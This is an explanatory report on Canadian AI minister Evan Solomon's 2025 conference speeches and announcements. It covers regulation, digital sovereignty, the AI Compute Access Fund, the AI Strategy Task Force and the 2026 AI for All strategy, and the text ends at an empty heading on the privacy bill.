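# Evan Solomon's 2025 conference speeches on artificial intelligence in Canada

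## Who is Evan Solomon, and what policy did he bring to the conference circuit?

Evan Solomon is a Canadian politician and former broadcaster. Prime Minister Mark Carney named him the country's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation on 13 May 2025, two weeks after he won the seat of Toronto Centre for the Liberals in his first election, on 28 April. He had hosted political programmes on the public broadcaster CBC and the private network CTV, and later held a senior post at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, according to his official Government of Canada biography, *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025). CBC fired him in 2015 after a Toronto Star report alleged that he had used his contacts as a journalist to broker secret art deals, including a sale to Carney, according to *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*,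 a report by the technology news site BetaKit.

Carney created the post by splitting the old innovation ministry. Mélanie Joly took industry, and Solomon took AI and digital innovation, along with the federal development agency for southern Ontario. The limits of his authority were unclear. In Darpan's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025), a Canadian Press story, two University of Ottawa professors welcomed the move but had questions about it. Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law, asked which minister would handle AI and copyright. Florian Martin-Bariteau asked who would bring AI into the public service, since other ministers were already responsible for government transformation and the Treasury Board. Geist (2025), in *Solomon’s Choice*, called the new office "an impossible job dressed up in ambition".

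### The policy he inherited

Canada launched its national AI strategy in 2017, long before it had an AI minister. The initial $125 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise) was mostly meant to attract and keep researchers. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research led that work with three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes a second phase, which added $443.8 million from the 2021 budget and $174 million in late 2024 and shifted towards helping businesses develop and use AI. "Adoption", the word Solomon would emphasize most, had therefore been federal policy for about four years when he took office. The long-standing complaint was that the policy had not worked very well, and that Canada trained excellent researchers but struggled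 to turn their work into companies or to keep the intellectual property at home.

The big money was newer. In April 2024 Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau, announced a $2.4 billion AI package, and $2 billion of it was for compute, meaning the processing power, chips and data centres that AI systems need for training and running. Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides the sum three ways:

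- up to $700 million to draw private investment into AI data centres in Canada
- up to $1 billion for public supercomputers, including up to $200 million for quick additions to existing machines
- up to $300 million to help Canadian businesses buy computing time

The strategy came out on 5 December 2024. The next day, the government promised up to $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute*, 2024).

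The same April package included $50 million for an AI safety institute and $5.1 million, about 0.2 percent of the total, for the office that would enforce Canada's first AI law (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). That share is relevant to Solomon's account of what the previous government had overdone.

The proposed law was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), one of three acts in Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy rules for private companies. Under AIDA, firms that built or ran "high-impact" AI systems would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias. An AI and Data Commissioner would have monitored companies and ordered outside audits. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* also lists criminal provisions for using unlawfully obtained data to develop AI, for reckless deployment that poses serious harm, and for deployment with fraudulent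 intent to cause substantial economic loss. The commissioner's job was to support the innovation minister, who also promoted the industry, and critics objected to that lack of independence.

AIDA formally died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued at Trudeau's request. Prorogation closes a session and ends every unfinished bill. *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025), a note from the law firm Blakes, explains that a government that wants to revive such a bill must reintroduce it and start again from first reading.

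But the bill had stalled before prorogation ended it. The government introduced it in June 2022, and Parliament of Canada's *C-27* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024, after which it had still not returned to the full House. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, attributes the failure to vague requirements, a closed drafting process that favoured selected industry groups, and a government that was falling apart. Ministers offered amendments in November 2023, but these did not win over the labour groups, human rights organisations and Assembly of First Nations that had already filed objections. Large technology companies objected that the bill was out of step with other major markets.

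Geist thought this meant Solomon had to choose. Canada could follow the European Union, whose AI Act had been the model for AIDA, and risk losing companies and capital to the United States, or it could copy the lighter American approach and have no good way to respond when AI did real harm.

### The Canada 2020 speech

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, at a one-day summit in Ottawa on how to get large national projects built. The audience was friendly, since the host was Canada 2020, a progressive think tank with close ties to the Liberal Party. Penrose's investigation of the group, *Canada 2020* (2025), describes direct links to the Prime Minister's Office.

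He set out four priorities for his ministry: scale up Canada's AI industry, drive adoption, build trust and secure sovereignty. Three days later, at the end of a trade visit to Paris, he described sovereignty more concretely as "sovereign data centres and secure cloud" in the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes a successful visit to VivaTech 2025 in Paris* (2025). Digital sovereignty here means Canadian control over the data, computing and software the country depends on.

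Solomon made headlines by saying that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and make sure the economy benefited from AI. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) has the fullest version of his analogy. He said it was hard to find "a saddle to throw on the bucking bronco called AI innovation", and that the task was instead to "make sure that the horse doesn't kick people in the face". In practice he meant data protection and privacy, which he named as his regulatory focus.

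The charge of over-indexing is much weaker on regulation than on warnings. The Trudeau government had issued warnings and signed an international AI treaty, and technology executives had complained for some time that Ottawa dwelt on the risks and was timid about buying AI for its own use. But no AI law ever passed, and the budget for enforcing one was a small fraction of the money going to compute.

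Solomon said that Bill C-27 was "not gone", but that the government would have to re-examine it in a new environment. The bill was procedurally dead, so he can only have meant that its contents might return. Reporters interpreted the remark differently. BetaKit put "not gone" in its headline, while Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*, took it to mean he was in no rush. Later events fit Hemmadi's reading better. Solomon told The Logic, in *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*, that AIDA would not come back wholesale. The privacy half took another year, with Solomon tabling a new data protection bill in June 2026. It was the last of four government bills touching on AI, and Osman (2026) reported that many of the four bills' measures would not be enforced for years.

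Solomon's reason for going slowly was that the United States and China had, in his words, "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation", so Canada would not write its own rules in isolation. According to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*, he said the government would not shut itself in "a little black box", consult 5,000 people, survey what other countries do, devise a Canadian solution and go it alone, which he called a "waste of time". Global News applied that phrase only to going it alone. Without a transcript, it is hard to say whether he was dismissing public consultation or the idea of acting without allies.

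Either way it was an awkward thing to say about this particular file, because the main complaint about AIDA had been too little consultation. BetaKit cited a count by Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, of whom the government had consulted on Bill C-27: 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups. That is 85 percent business. On how to spend the compute money, by contrast, the same government had heard from more than 1,000 stakeholders in a single summer. (Solomon did open a public consultation that October, though a 30-day one.)

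Most of the rest of the speech was about spending. The government would "invest billions of dollars", some of it already budgeted, and use its own contracts to "champion our champions". He named Cohere and Ada, a Canadian company whose AI agents answer customer-service questions, and suggested that such tools could cut waiting times at the tax agency. Defence money would also help startups whose products have both military and civilian uses, because they could win a federal contract and show it to foreign investors as proof that the product worked. For smaller firms, which lag behind large ones in using AI, he floated tax credits and flow-through shares, which let a company pass tax deductions on to the people who buy its stock. Both ideas came from the Liberal election platform. Geist had warned the month before that federal money would never be more than "a rounding error" in global AI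 spending, and that a tenure built on funding announcements would be a failure.

Solomon also claimed that AI adoption could raise Canada's gross domestic product by up to eight percent. BetaKit noted that a study by Microsoft Canada and the consultancy Accenture had projected a similar gain, but in labour productivity and by 2030. It contrasted this with a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces, which found limited productivity gains from AI chatbots. The first study is a forecast, written partly by a company that sells AI, and "up to" makes the number a maximum. The second measured actual results, but only for the chatbots of the time, so it is weak evidence about later, more capable systems. In 2025, no measured result supported the eight percent figure.

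### First reactions

The industry was mostly pleased. Adithya Rao, an investment director at Scale AI, which promotes AI in Canadian business with federal funding, wrote that the shift from regulation to adoption was "exactly what Canada's AI ecosystem needed". Rao particularly liked the idea of government contracts as a seal of approval.

Benjamin Bergen, president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology lobby group, also welcomed the approach, but with a warning. He told BetaKit that adopting AI brings some productivity, but there is more money in being the country that sells it. He said, "We need to ensure that Canadians own this technology." The speech leaves a gap here, because a bank or hospital that buys an American chatbot counts towards adoption but does nothing for Canadian ownership, so two of the four priorities can conflict. The Cohere grant already had some of this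 problem. Hemmadi reported that the $240 million would buy computing capacity at a Canadian data centre that CoreWeave, an American firm, was building.

Mike Murchison, chief executive of Ada, one of the companies Solomon held up as champions, also wanted more AI adoption but did not see regulation and growth as a trade-off. In a memo for Build Canada, a pro-business policy platform, he proposed reviving Bill C-27 with provisions to treat AI as a public good, along with stricter transparency rules for the government's own systems.

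Solomon's trust priority got the least enthusiastic reception. In *Canada’s new AI minister says he won’t ‘over-index’ on AI regulation*, Shankar (2025) quoted his line that Canada's fight was "to define it, to shape it and to lead it", and replied that how it would do so remained to be seen. Shankar also noted a recent survey finding that most Canadians did not consider AI trustworthy.

Solomon sounded a little different that same week at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. He said he feared other states would "leapfrog ahead of us", but also feared "unconstrained development without any ethics and values".

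### His main appearances in 2025

Solomon repeated the four priorities for the rest of the year, but some of his appearances are much better documented than others. The Empire Club of Canada, a Toronto speakers' forum, has the best record, with both video and audio of his September address in *Building the Economy of the Future and The AI Nation* (2025). For Canada 2020, only reporters' quotations and a photograph seem to be publicly available, though the organiser or the ministry may have a transcript or video.

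Solomon introduced his "light, tight, right" formula for regulation at Toronto Tech Week. Official notices give the dates of the events there, including a Government of Canada (2025) release on a day at the MaRS innovation hub and a Government of Canada (2025) notice of a funding announcement. Government of Canada's *Minister Joly and Minister Solomon to participate in ALL IN 2025* (2025) gives the date of his Montréal keynote, and Global News (2025) covered what he said there, including the launch of the AI Strategy Task Force. The source for his talk with the head of Amii is the host's own write-up, Amii's *Canadian AI at a “hinge moment of history”* (2025), which is friendly and selective.

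Two more interviews lack a firm date. Solomon spoke on stage in Toronto at The Logic's *Sovereignty, data, control* (2025) summit, and the outlet published highlights. He also recorded a podcast before an audience at the Creative Destruction Lab, a startup programme, available as RBC's *Canada’s AI Opportunity with Minister of Artificial Intelligence Evan Solomon*. More speeches followed in November.

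| Date (2025) | Event | City | Kind | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Canada 2020 summit | Ottawa | Speech and interview on stage | Press quotations (Global News, BetaKit, Hemmadi) |
| Week of 10 June | VivaTech | Paris | Interview on stage | Press quotations (BetaKit), official release; probably video on YouTube |
| 25 June | Frontiers of AI, Toronto Tech Week | Toronto | Remarks | Official release (Government of Canada) |
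| 26 June | Toronto Region Board of Trade | Toronto | Announcement | Official notice (Government of Canada) |
| 8 September | Fireside chat with Amii's chief executive | Edmonton (Amii's base) | Interview on stage | Host's summary with quotations (Amii) |
| 24 September | ALL IN | Montréal | Keynote and announcement | Official notice (Government of Canada), press report (Global News) |
| 26 September | Empire Club of Canada | Toronto | Keynote and interview on stage | Full video and audio (Empire Club of Canada) |

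## What did he say and announce at Toronto Tech Week in June 2025?

Toronto Tech Week, a citywide series of events for the technology industry, ran from 23 to 27 June 2025. Solomon attended two weeks after his Canada 2020 speech. He set out his position at a private lunch, on a podcast, in an interview and in some short public remarks, rather than in a conventional keynote.

Solomon set out most of the policy on 24 June at the Super Session of the Creative Destruction Lab (CDL), a startup programme, where he spoke at a closed lunch for chief executives. The main record is BetaKit's *“Light, tight, right” regulation*. BetaKit, the week's official media partner, also interviewed him afterwards. He made his remark about backing winners at the lunch, and most of his comments on regulation, copyright and sovereignty in the interview.

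At the same event he recorded the 200th episode of Disruptors, a podcast from the bank RBC, with John Stackhouse and Sonia Sennik. He called the arrival of AI a "Gutenberg moment", comparing it to the printing press, and described his four priorities. The conversation drew on an RBC report about why Canadian companies hesitate to adopt AI, which the bank attributes to an "imagination gap". RBC's write-up is promotional and quotes him very little, so it is much weaker evidence of his views than the BetaKit article.

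The public part of Solomon's Tech Week was on 25 June. The innovation hub MaRS (2025) gave him and its chief executive, Grace Lee Reynolds, ten minutes in its programme to open a free, sold-out morning event, just before a panel on Canada's "sovereign compute conundrum". He went to the Vector Institute that afternoon.

### Backing winners

"We can't run a sprinkler system on innovation," Solomon told the lunch guests. He wanted Ottawa to give more targeted support, and to "champion" Canada's AI winners and help them grow. The room applauded. (A room full of technology executives is about the friendliest audience this idea could have.)

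BetaKit's account includes no test for who counts as a winner. Deciding that is the hard part, since most venture investors can't reliably spot winners early. A programme that fit the slogan came a year later, in the AI for All strategy of June 2026. The strategy included a $500 million fund to take equity stakes in promising Canadian AI firms, as Scott (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*. An equity stake gives the public a share of the gains if the company does well and of the losses if it fails.

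Solomon also wanted Canada to keep the intellectual property of its successful companies. He compared losing it to "giving away oil" and said Canada did not want to be a "farm system to other countries", a reference to minor-league clubs that train players for richer teams. The issue was pressing in quantum computing, because the US Department of Defense was running a Quantum Benchmarking Initiative and Canada risked losing quantum companies to the United States. Solomon called it a "national priority" to keep these firms' headquarters and inventions in Canada. He said the government was "working on a process" for this but gave no details.

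### "Light, tight, right"

On regulation, Solomon told the lunch audience that Canada "shouldn't abandon risk mitigation" but should "not choke off our innovators". In the interview, he summed up this position by saying Canada needed "light, tight, [and] right" AI regulation.

The slogan is catchy but hard to turn into a rule. "Light" presumably means few obligations. "Tight" could mean narrowly aimed or strictly enforced, which are very different things for a company that has to comply. "Right" adds nothing, since everyone who proposes a regulation thinks it is right. The fight over AIDA had been about which systems the law should cover and how independent its enforcer would be, and the slogan settles neither. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants could not tell from it whether to expect an outside audit, a disclosure rule or no requirements.

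Solomon said the government would not revive AIDA, though it was considering which parts to carry over into a new framework. BetaKit does not report which parts. "We are not going to just repeat what happened," he said. AI for All came a year later without an AI-specific law.

The new framework was also supposed to settle how copyright applies to AI. The central dispute is whether AI companies may train their models on books, songs and news articles without permission or payment. Solomon said that protecting "our cultural sovereignty and our cultural creators" was "foundational" to the government, but put off the decision. He said the "court cases have to play out" first so that Ottawa could see "what the market signal on compensation might be". Geist had asked in May which minister would handle AI and copyright, and Solomon spoke as if the job were partly his.

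Waiting makes some sense. If the courts decide that training requires a licence, companies and publishers will negotiate prices, and the government can then consider those prices when it legislates. But a court can only decide what the existing law allows, and Parliament can change that law without waiting for a ruling. The delay also favours AI companies, which can keep training on the disputed material in the meantime, while a writer who cannot afford to sue gets nothing.

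### Defence money and foreign partners

Solomon had already said in Ottawa that defence contracts could help startups. In Toronto he cited the United States as the model and said Canada's higher defence spending was a chance to use "national security as a form of industrial policy". The government would buy from Canadian firms for security reasons, and those purchases would also build up an industry. He told BetaKit that the new spending "must include" technology with both civilian and military uses, and that computing capacity, data, cybersecurity, quantum and AI were matters of national security.

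This is probably the most practical part of his case for backing winners, because a large, reliable customer is often worth more to a startup than a grant. But a company may shape its product around one military buyer and then struggle to sell it to anyone else. Insisting on civilian uses as well reduces that risk.

Solomon was less nationalist about sovereignty than his oil comparison suggests. "You don't take all your toys and go home alone," he told BetaKit, adding that "sovereignty does not mean solitude". He favoured working with other countries because "it's very difficult to make every part of that [AI] stack Canadian." The stack is everything an AI product depends on, from chips and data centres to cloud software, models and applications. Canada has companies that build models, such as Cohere, but it gets its most advanced chips from abroad. Solomon also expected to need foreign capital.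 He pointed to partnerships with France, the United Kingdom and Germany, and said American investors were welcome on terms that protected Canadian-headquartered companies, jobs and innovation and used Canadian equipment.

Everything then depends on the terms. The rules of the compute fund that he opened that week were looser than this language suggests.

### HealthSpark

At the Vector Institute, Solomon announced $3.5 million for HealthSpark, a programme for startups and growing companies that develop AI for health care. Vector would give them training, mentorship, introductions and AI engineering help. The money came through the federal development agency for southern Ontario.

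This was an ordinary grant by the agency's standards. The agency had put over $417 million into more than 110 AI projects since 2015, according to the Government of Canada, which works out to roughly $3.8 million each. The announcement set no target for how many companies HealthSpark should help or how many products should reach patients, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

### The AI Compute Access Fund

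In the bigger announcement on 25 June, Solomon opened applications for the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing power that they rent over the internet (Government of Canada, 2025). Companies had until 31 July, about five weeks, to apply. The Trudeau government had announced the fund on 5 December 2024 as part of the compute strategy, and François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, had launched it on 7 March 2025, according to a separate Government of Canada (2025) release. The sum was up to $300 million all three times, so Solomon's announcement added no new money.

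The federal innovation department, ISED, set out the rules in its *Program Guide* (2025). An applicant generally had to be a for-profit Canadian company with fewer than 500 employees and a research team in Canada. It also needed either revenue or a Series A round, usually a startup's first large venture investment. Its eligible computing costs had to be between $100,000 and $5 million, and it could spend the money on training a model, adapting an existing one or running one for customers. Companies had to pay their bills first and claim the money back later, which is awkward for a startup short of cash. ISED could also require a company with weaker benefits for Canada to repay the money.

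The fund covered up to two thirds of the cost if the provider was Canadian and up to half if it was foreign, with nothing for foreign compute from April 2027. At those maximum rates, a company with $900,000 in eligible costs would pay $300,000 with a Canadian provider and $450,000 with a foreign one. A Canadian provider could therefore charge up to 50 percent more for the same work before the company would save money by going abroad.

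But the guide defined "Canadian" providers broadly. A provider needed a Canadian corporation and had to keep its computers and data in Canada, and the Canadian arms of multinationals were explicitly eligible. An American cloud company's Canadian subsidiary with a data centre in Québec could therefore qualify its customers for the higher rate, even though its parent would still be subject to American law. That is a broad definition for a fund within a "sovereign" compute strategy, but there was a practical reason for it, since ISED cited the shortage of domestic capacity as one reason for having the fund.

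ISED aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days of the deadline, or by mid-December 2025 at the latest. Solomon announced the first awards on 12 May 2026, more than nine months after the deadline. They totalled $66 million for 44 companies, with projects ranging from drug discovery to wildfire detection, according to the Government of Canada (2026). On 26 November 2026 he added 45 companies and more than $52 million, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. The total is now over $118 million for 89 companies.

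That is about $1.3 million per company, which looks like a thin spread of the money. This is partly deliberate, because ISED's criteria include distribution across regions and sectors if there are more good applications than money.

AI for All had added $700 million, bringing the total to $1 billion. Riehl reported that demand had far exceeded the original $300 million, yet 17 months after applications opened, the announced awards came to only about 40 percent of that amount. Slow assessment, weak applications or both could explain the gap between demand and awards.

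The November announcement also changed the rates, and ownership now counts. The fund pays up to 80 percent if the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50 percent otherwise. Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, likewise describes higher support for computing "owned and run in Canada". On the same $900,000 of compute, the most the fund would pay is:

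| Provider | 2025 rules | November 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned, computers in Canada | $600,000 | $720,000 |
| Foreign-owned, computers in Canada | $600,000 | $450,000 |
| Foreign, computers abroad | $450,000 (until March 2027) | $450,000 or nothing |

The last entry is uncertain because Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*, limits the 50 percent rate to providers based in Canada, while Riehl doesn't mention that limit.

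This clearly leaves foreign-owned clouds with Canadian data centres worse off. On a $900,000 bill, a company now pays $180,000 if the provider is Canadian-owned and $450,000 if it is foreign-owned. The Canadian-owned provider could charge two and a half times as much as its rival and the customer would pay the same. This strongly promotes sovereignty, but it also removes much of the pressure on Canadian providers to keep prices down, and some of the subsidy could end up covering higher prices.

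The new call for proposals is only for health and life science companies, and applications are due by 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

### The 20 percent tax credit

Solomon also told the CDL lunch that Canada had a trust deficit on AI and needed to adopt it faster to improve productivity. He repeated a promise of a 20 percent tax credit for small and medium-sized businesses that adopt AI. If all the costs qualified, a firm spending $50,000 would get $10,000 back.

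The Liberal election platform had limited the credit to businesses that could show job increases, according to EY's *Canadian Liberal Party's 2025 election platform tax measures* (2025). This condition is an odd fit with productivity, because a firm that used AI to do more work with the same staff would not qualify.

Investment Executive's *Liberal tax promise tracker* (2025), written just after the November 2025 budget passed, listed the credit among platform promises with no updates. The credit is also missing from the Government of Canada's *Tax measures* (2026), which sets out in full the tax proposals in the spring 2026 economic update.

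AI for All offered smaller firms other kinds of help. Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* lists an existing $500 million programme at the Business Development Bank of Canada and another $500 million for a Regional AI Initiative. That summary and Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy* mention only two forms of tax relief, the existing research and development credit and the "Productivity Super-Deduction" from the 2025 budget. The deduction lets companies write off investments such as factory buildings faster. A small accounting firm that only subscribes to an AI tool would get little from either tax measure.

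## What did he say and announce at ALL IN in Montréal in September 2025?

ALL IN is a yearly AI conference in Montréal organised by Scale AI, one of five industry clusters that the federal government co-funds. The 2025 edition drew more than 6,000 people from nearly 40 countries, according to the Government of Canada's *Ministers Joly and Solomon meet the future of AI* (2025). Solomon gave a keynote on the morning of 24 September, then joined a panel with Cohere and took questions from reporters.

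Solomon's main announcement was that Canada would have a refreshed national AI strategy by the end of the year, and that a task force would have 30 days to help shape it. This was new, unlike the compute fund in June. Much of the speech was about why the country needed the refreshed strategy.

### The "farm team" warning

Global News' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says* (2025) reported that Solomon called digital sovereignty "the most pressing policy and democratic issue of our time". He wanted Canada to have a "digital economy that someone else can't decide to turn off" and compared building one to the railway and highway projects of earlier generations.

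He also repeated the sports metaphor he had used in Toronto, saying that Canada should not be a "farm team" for another economy. Nor should it be a "branch plant", the Canadian term for a local factory with a foreign owner. He said Canada was not building up companies just so that a buyer could take them over and leave.

These are separate problems that need separate solutions. If an American firm buys a Canadian startup and moves it to California, Canada loses jobs and intellectual property, but nobody's data is necessarily at risk. If a foreign supplier switches off software that hospitals depend on, it hardly matters who owns Canada's startups. Solomon told reporters afterwards about another worry, that foreign courts could get hold of Canadian data, which has little to do with either problem.

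### The CLOUD Act

The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel companies under US jurisdiction to hand over electronic data, even if it is stored in another country. Solomon said Canadians were concerned about it and that digital sovereignty meant data being "free from coercion", according to BetaKit's *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule* (2025). He wanted sensitive health, financial and personal data to stay under Canadian law, in data centres under Canadian control.

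Storing data in Canada does not achieve this by itself. Geist (2026) explains in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* that the legal test is whether the company has enough links to the United States for a court there to give it a binding order, and whether it has possession, custody or control of the records.

Take a Montréal hospital that needs a host for its patient records. If it picks an American cloud company's data centre in Québec, a US court can order the company to produce the files. A Canadian-owned host with a big American business could be in the same position, because ownership isn't the test either. Only a host without significant American ties is reliably out of reach. (Encryption helps if the hospital alone holds the keys, but that is hard to arrange when the host has to run AI on the data.)

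According to Geist, the Treasury Board, which sets the rules for the government's own computing, admits that foreign courts may still be able to reach the data even if the supplier is Canadian or the servers are in Canada. The Board says the government has full legal control only if it runs the service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

Solomon's answer at the press conference was "sovereign AI, built here, located here with Canadian hardware". But Canadian hardware does not protect data from a court order, and the most advanced chips would still come from abroad. His demand for Canadian control was more useful, though it is not enough for any Canadian company that also operates in the United States.

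Solomon said there would be three models of digital sovereignty: highly secure, hybrid and publicly available. BetaKit's report has no definitions of them. Presumably the most sensitive files would go into the secure model and ordinary material onto commercial clouds, with hybrid systems using some of each. That would be sensible, since fully protecting everything would be very expensive. The hard part is deciding what is sensitive enough, and the provinces will have a say in that for much of the country's health data.

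### Capital, customers and compute

Solomon said Canadian entrepreneurs were worried about access to capital, customers and compute. The access fund he had opened in June was meant to help with compute.

Solomon promised new tools to help startups raise money in Canada. BetaKit mentioned seed and early-stage rounds, while *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the measures would also cover the growth stage. The $500 million equity fund that followed in 2026 is for growth capital, so it mostly helps companies that are past the early rounds.

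Solomon said government was "a powerful validator and a powerful customer", and he gave Cohere as the example. The company had signed a memorandum of understanding with Ottawa the month before to work on AI in the public service. Such documents usually set out intentions without committing anyone to buy anything, so the agreement was weak evidence that government was a powerful customer.

Cohere has since received much bigger support, but as an investment. Ottawa will invest up to $1.6 billion in the company, which is valued at $35.7 billion, according to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, The Logic, 2026) and a related report. That maximum is more than three times the size of the whole growth fund. If all of it buys shares at that valuation, the public will own about 4.5 percent of Cohere. The stake gives Ottawa a financial reason to buy from Cohere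 even when a rival has the better product.

Money, contracts and cheap computing make it easier to grow a company in Canada, but they don't solve the farm-team problem because they also make the company more attractive to foreign buyers. The founders can still accept a foreign offer unless the support comes with conditions on a sale.

### Deepfakes, scams and children

"Canadians aren't going to embrace AI if they fear deepfakes, if they fear scams," Solomon said, or if all they hear about is job losses. His main remedy was to modernize the 25-year-old privacy law that covers private companies. He promised protections for children and against deepfakes, and clear standards for using data, which he said would also unlock investment.

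A privacy law is a reasonable tool against an app that harvests children's data, because a regulator can fine the app's owner. It works poorly against a scammer who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, since the scammer is already breaking the law and may well be in another country. A privacy law also doesn't address job losses, which Solomon listed among the fears.

Solomon argues for trust mainly as a way to get people to use AI. That isn't wrong, but better marketing can raise trust without making the products safer, so adoption figures alone won't show whether he has succeeded.

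### The AI Strategy Task Force

Solomon named the members two days later, on 26 September, at the Empire Club of Canada in Toronto, where he spoke about how to make the country strong in AI and quantum computing. He called AI "the second great technological revolution in the last quarter-century".

The members' job was to consult their own networks on eight themes, come up with "bold, practical" ideas and report to him in November. Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* (2025) lists 28 people:

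| Theme | Members |
|---|---|
| Research and talent | Gail Murphy (University of British Columbia), Diane Gutiw (CGI), Michael Bowling (University of Alberta), Arvind Gupta (University of Toronto) |
| Adoption in industry and government | Olivier Blais (Moov AI), Cari Covent (technology executive), Dan Debow (Build Canada) |
| Commercialization | Louis Têtu (Coveo), Michael Serbinis (League), Adam Keating (CoLab) |
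| Scaling champions and attracting investment | Patrick Pichette (Inovia Capital), Ajay Agrawal (University of Toronto), Sonia Sennik (Creative Destruction Lab), Ben Bergen (Council of Canadian Innovators) |
| Safe AI and public trust | Mary Wells (University of Waterloo), Joelle Pineau (Cohere), Taylor Owen (Center for Media, Technology and Democracy), Doyin Adeyemi (student, University of Toronto) |
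| Education and skills | Natiea Vinson (First Nations Technology Council), Alex Laplante (Royal Bank of Canada), David Naylor (University of Toronto), Sarah Ryan (Canadian Union of Public Employees) |
| Infrastructure | Garth Gibson (VDURA), Ian Rae (Aptum), Marc Etienne Ouimette (Digital Moment) |
| Security | Shelly Bruce (Centre for International Governance Innovation), James Neufeld (Samdesk), Sam Ramadori (LawZero) |

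Press reports give smaller numbers. On 24 September, before the names were public, Hemmadi reported 20 members and Global News about 20. BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force* listed 26 on the day of the speech, but not Adeyemi or Ryan, whom the government probably added later. Ryan is the only member from a trade union.

On stage with Nicole MacIntyre, the editor-in-chief of the Toronto Star, Solomon defended the 30-day limit. He said government suffered too often from "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis", and added, "We can't talk ourselves to death on this." Creating a new committee is inconsistent with that complaint, especially as Ottawa already had an Advisory Council on AI, which it had reshuffled that March. The council's two co-chairs, Gutiw and Blais, are both on the task force. The short deadline did at least limit the task force's deliberations.

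Solomon said he didn't expect praise for the list because "it ain't going to be perfect". Critics soon objected to the membership and the deadline.

### A strategy both early and late

Reports also differ on how far ahead of schedule the new strategy would be. BetaKit reported one year, while Global News quoted Solomon as saying "almost two years". BetaKit's version fits better with his remark in the keynote that the strategy had been due at the end of 2026.

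The government missed the 2025 date, moved it to early 2026 and missed that too. Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, about five months later than Solomon had promised at ALL IN, though about six months earlier than the date he said he had inherited.

The public consultation opened on 1 October 2025 as part of the same national sprint and received more than 11,000 submissions. The government did not publish its summary of them until February 2026. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist criticized that delay and saw a disconnect between what the government had heard and what it reported. The people giving advice had 30 days, while the government then took seven months to publish a strategy.

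### What is in AI for All

AI for All is a 50-page plan with six pillars. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) groups the plan's aims under trust, opportunity and sovereignty. The pillars cover all four priorities that Solomon set out in Ottawa a year earlier.

The national AI strategy's main target is to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12 to 60 percent by 2034, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). The government presents the strategy as a five-year plan, so the target date falls about three years after the plan ends. The strategy also projects a three percent gain in gross domestic product, less than half of the "up to eight percent" that Solomon had claimed in June 2025.

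The government does not plan to replace AIDA with another AI-specific law. It will rely on privacy and online safety bills, a voluntary "Canada Trusted AI Certification", work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Geist thought dropping the idea of an EU-style AI act was justifiable, because the approach had not caught on elsewhere and the EU was struggling to implement it. He was much less happy that companies would not have to disclose which works they used to train their models. This matters for the copyright dispute that Solomon wants the courts to resolve first, because a novelist who can't find out whether a company trained on her book will have trouble suing over it. Geist also said that privacy and online safety rules don't fully cover the risks of AI in hiring and policing.

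In the strategy, the government promises to make privacy a "fundamental right" and to protect children's information. New consumer rules would also cover practices such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses personal data to set each customer's price, according to CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026), a Canadian Press story. For its own use of personal data, the government commits only to keep reviewing the law.

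Geist noted that on the day of the launch, MPs were reviewing Bill C-22 clause by clause and the government was pressing for mandatory retention of metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when. He said it was "simply not credible" to call privacy a priority at the same time.

On sovereignty, the government promises a public supercomputer by 2031 and expects partnerships with private companies to deliver 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030. It acknowledges that sensitive data may fall under foreign law, and proposes infrastructure under Canadian control and law in response.

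Geist called this "sovereignty theatre" unless Canada also has a privacy law strong enough to work as a blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with foreign demands for data. He is right that buildings don't solve a legal problem. But a blocking statute wouldn't fully solve it either, because companies would face two conflicting orders, and a firm that earns most of its money in the United States may well obey the American one.

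### The privacy bill

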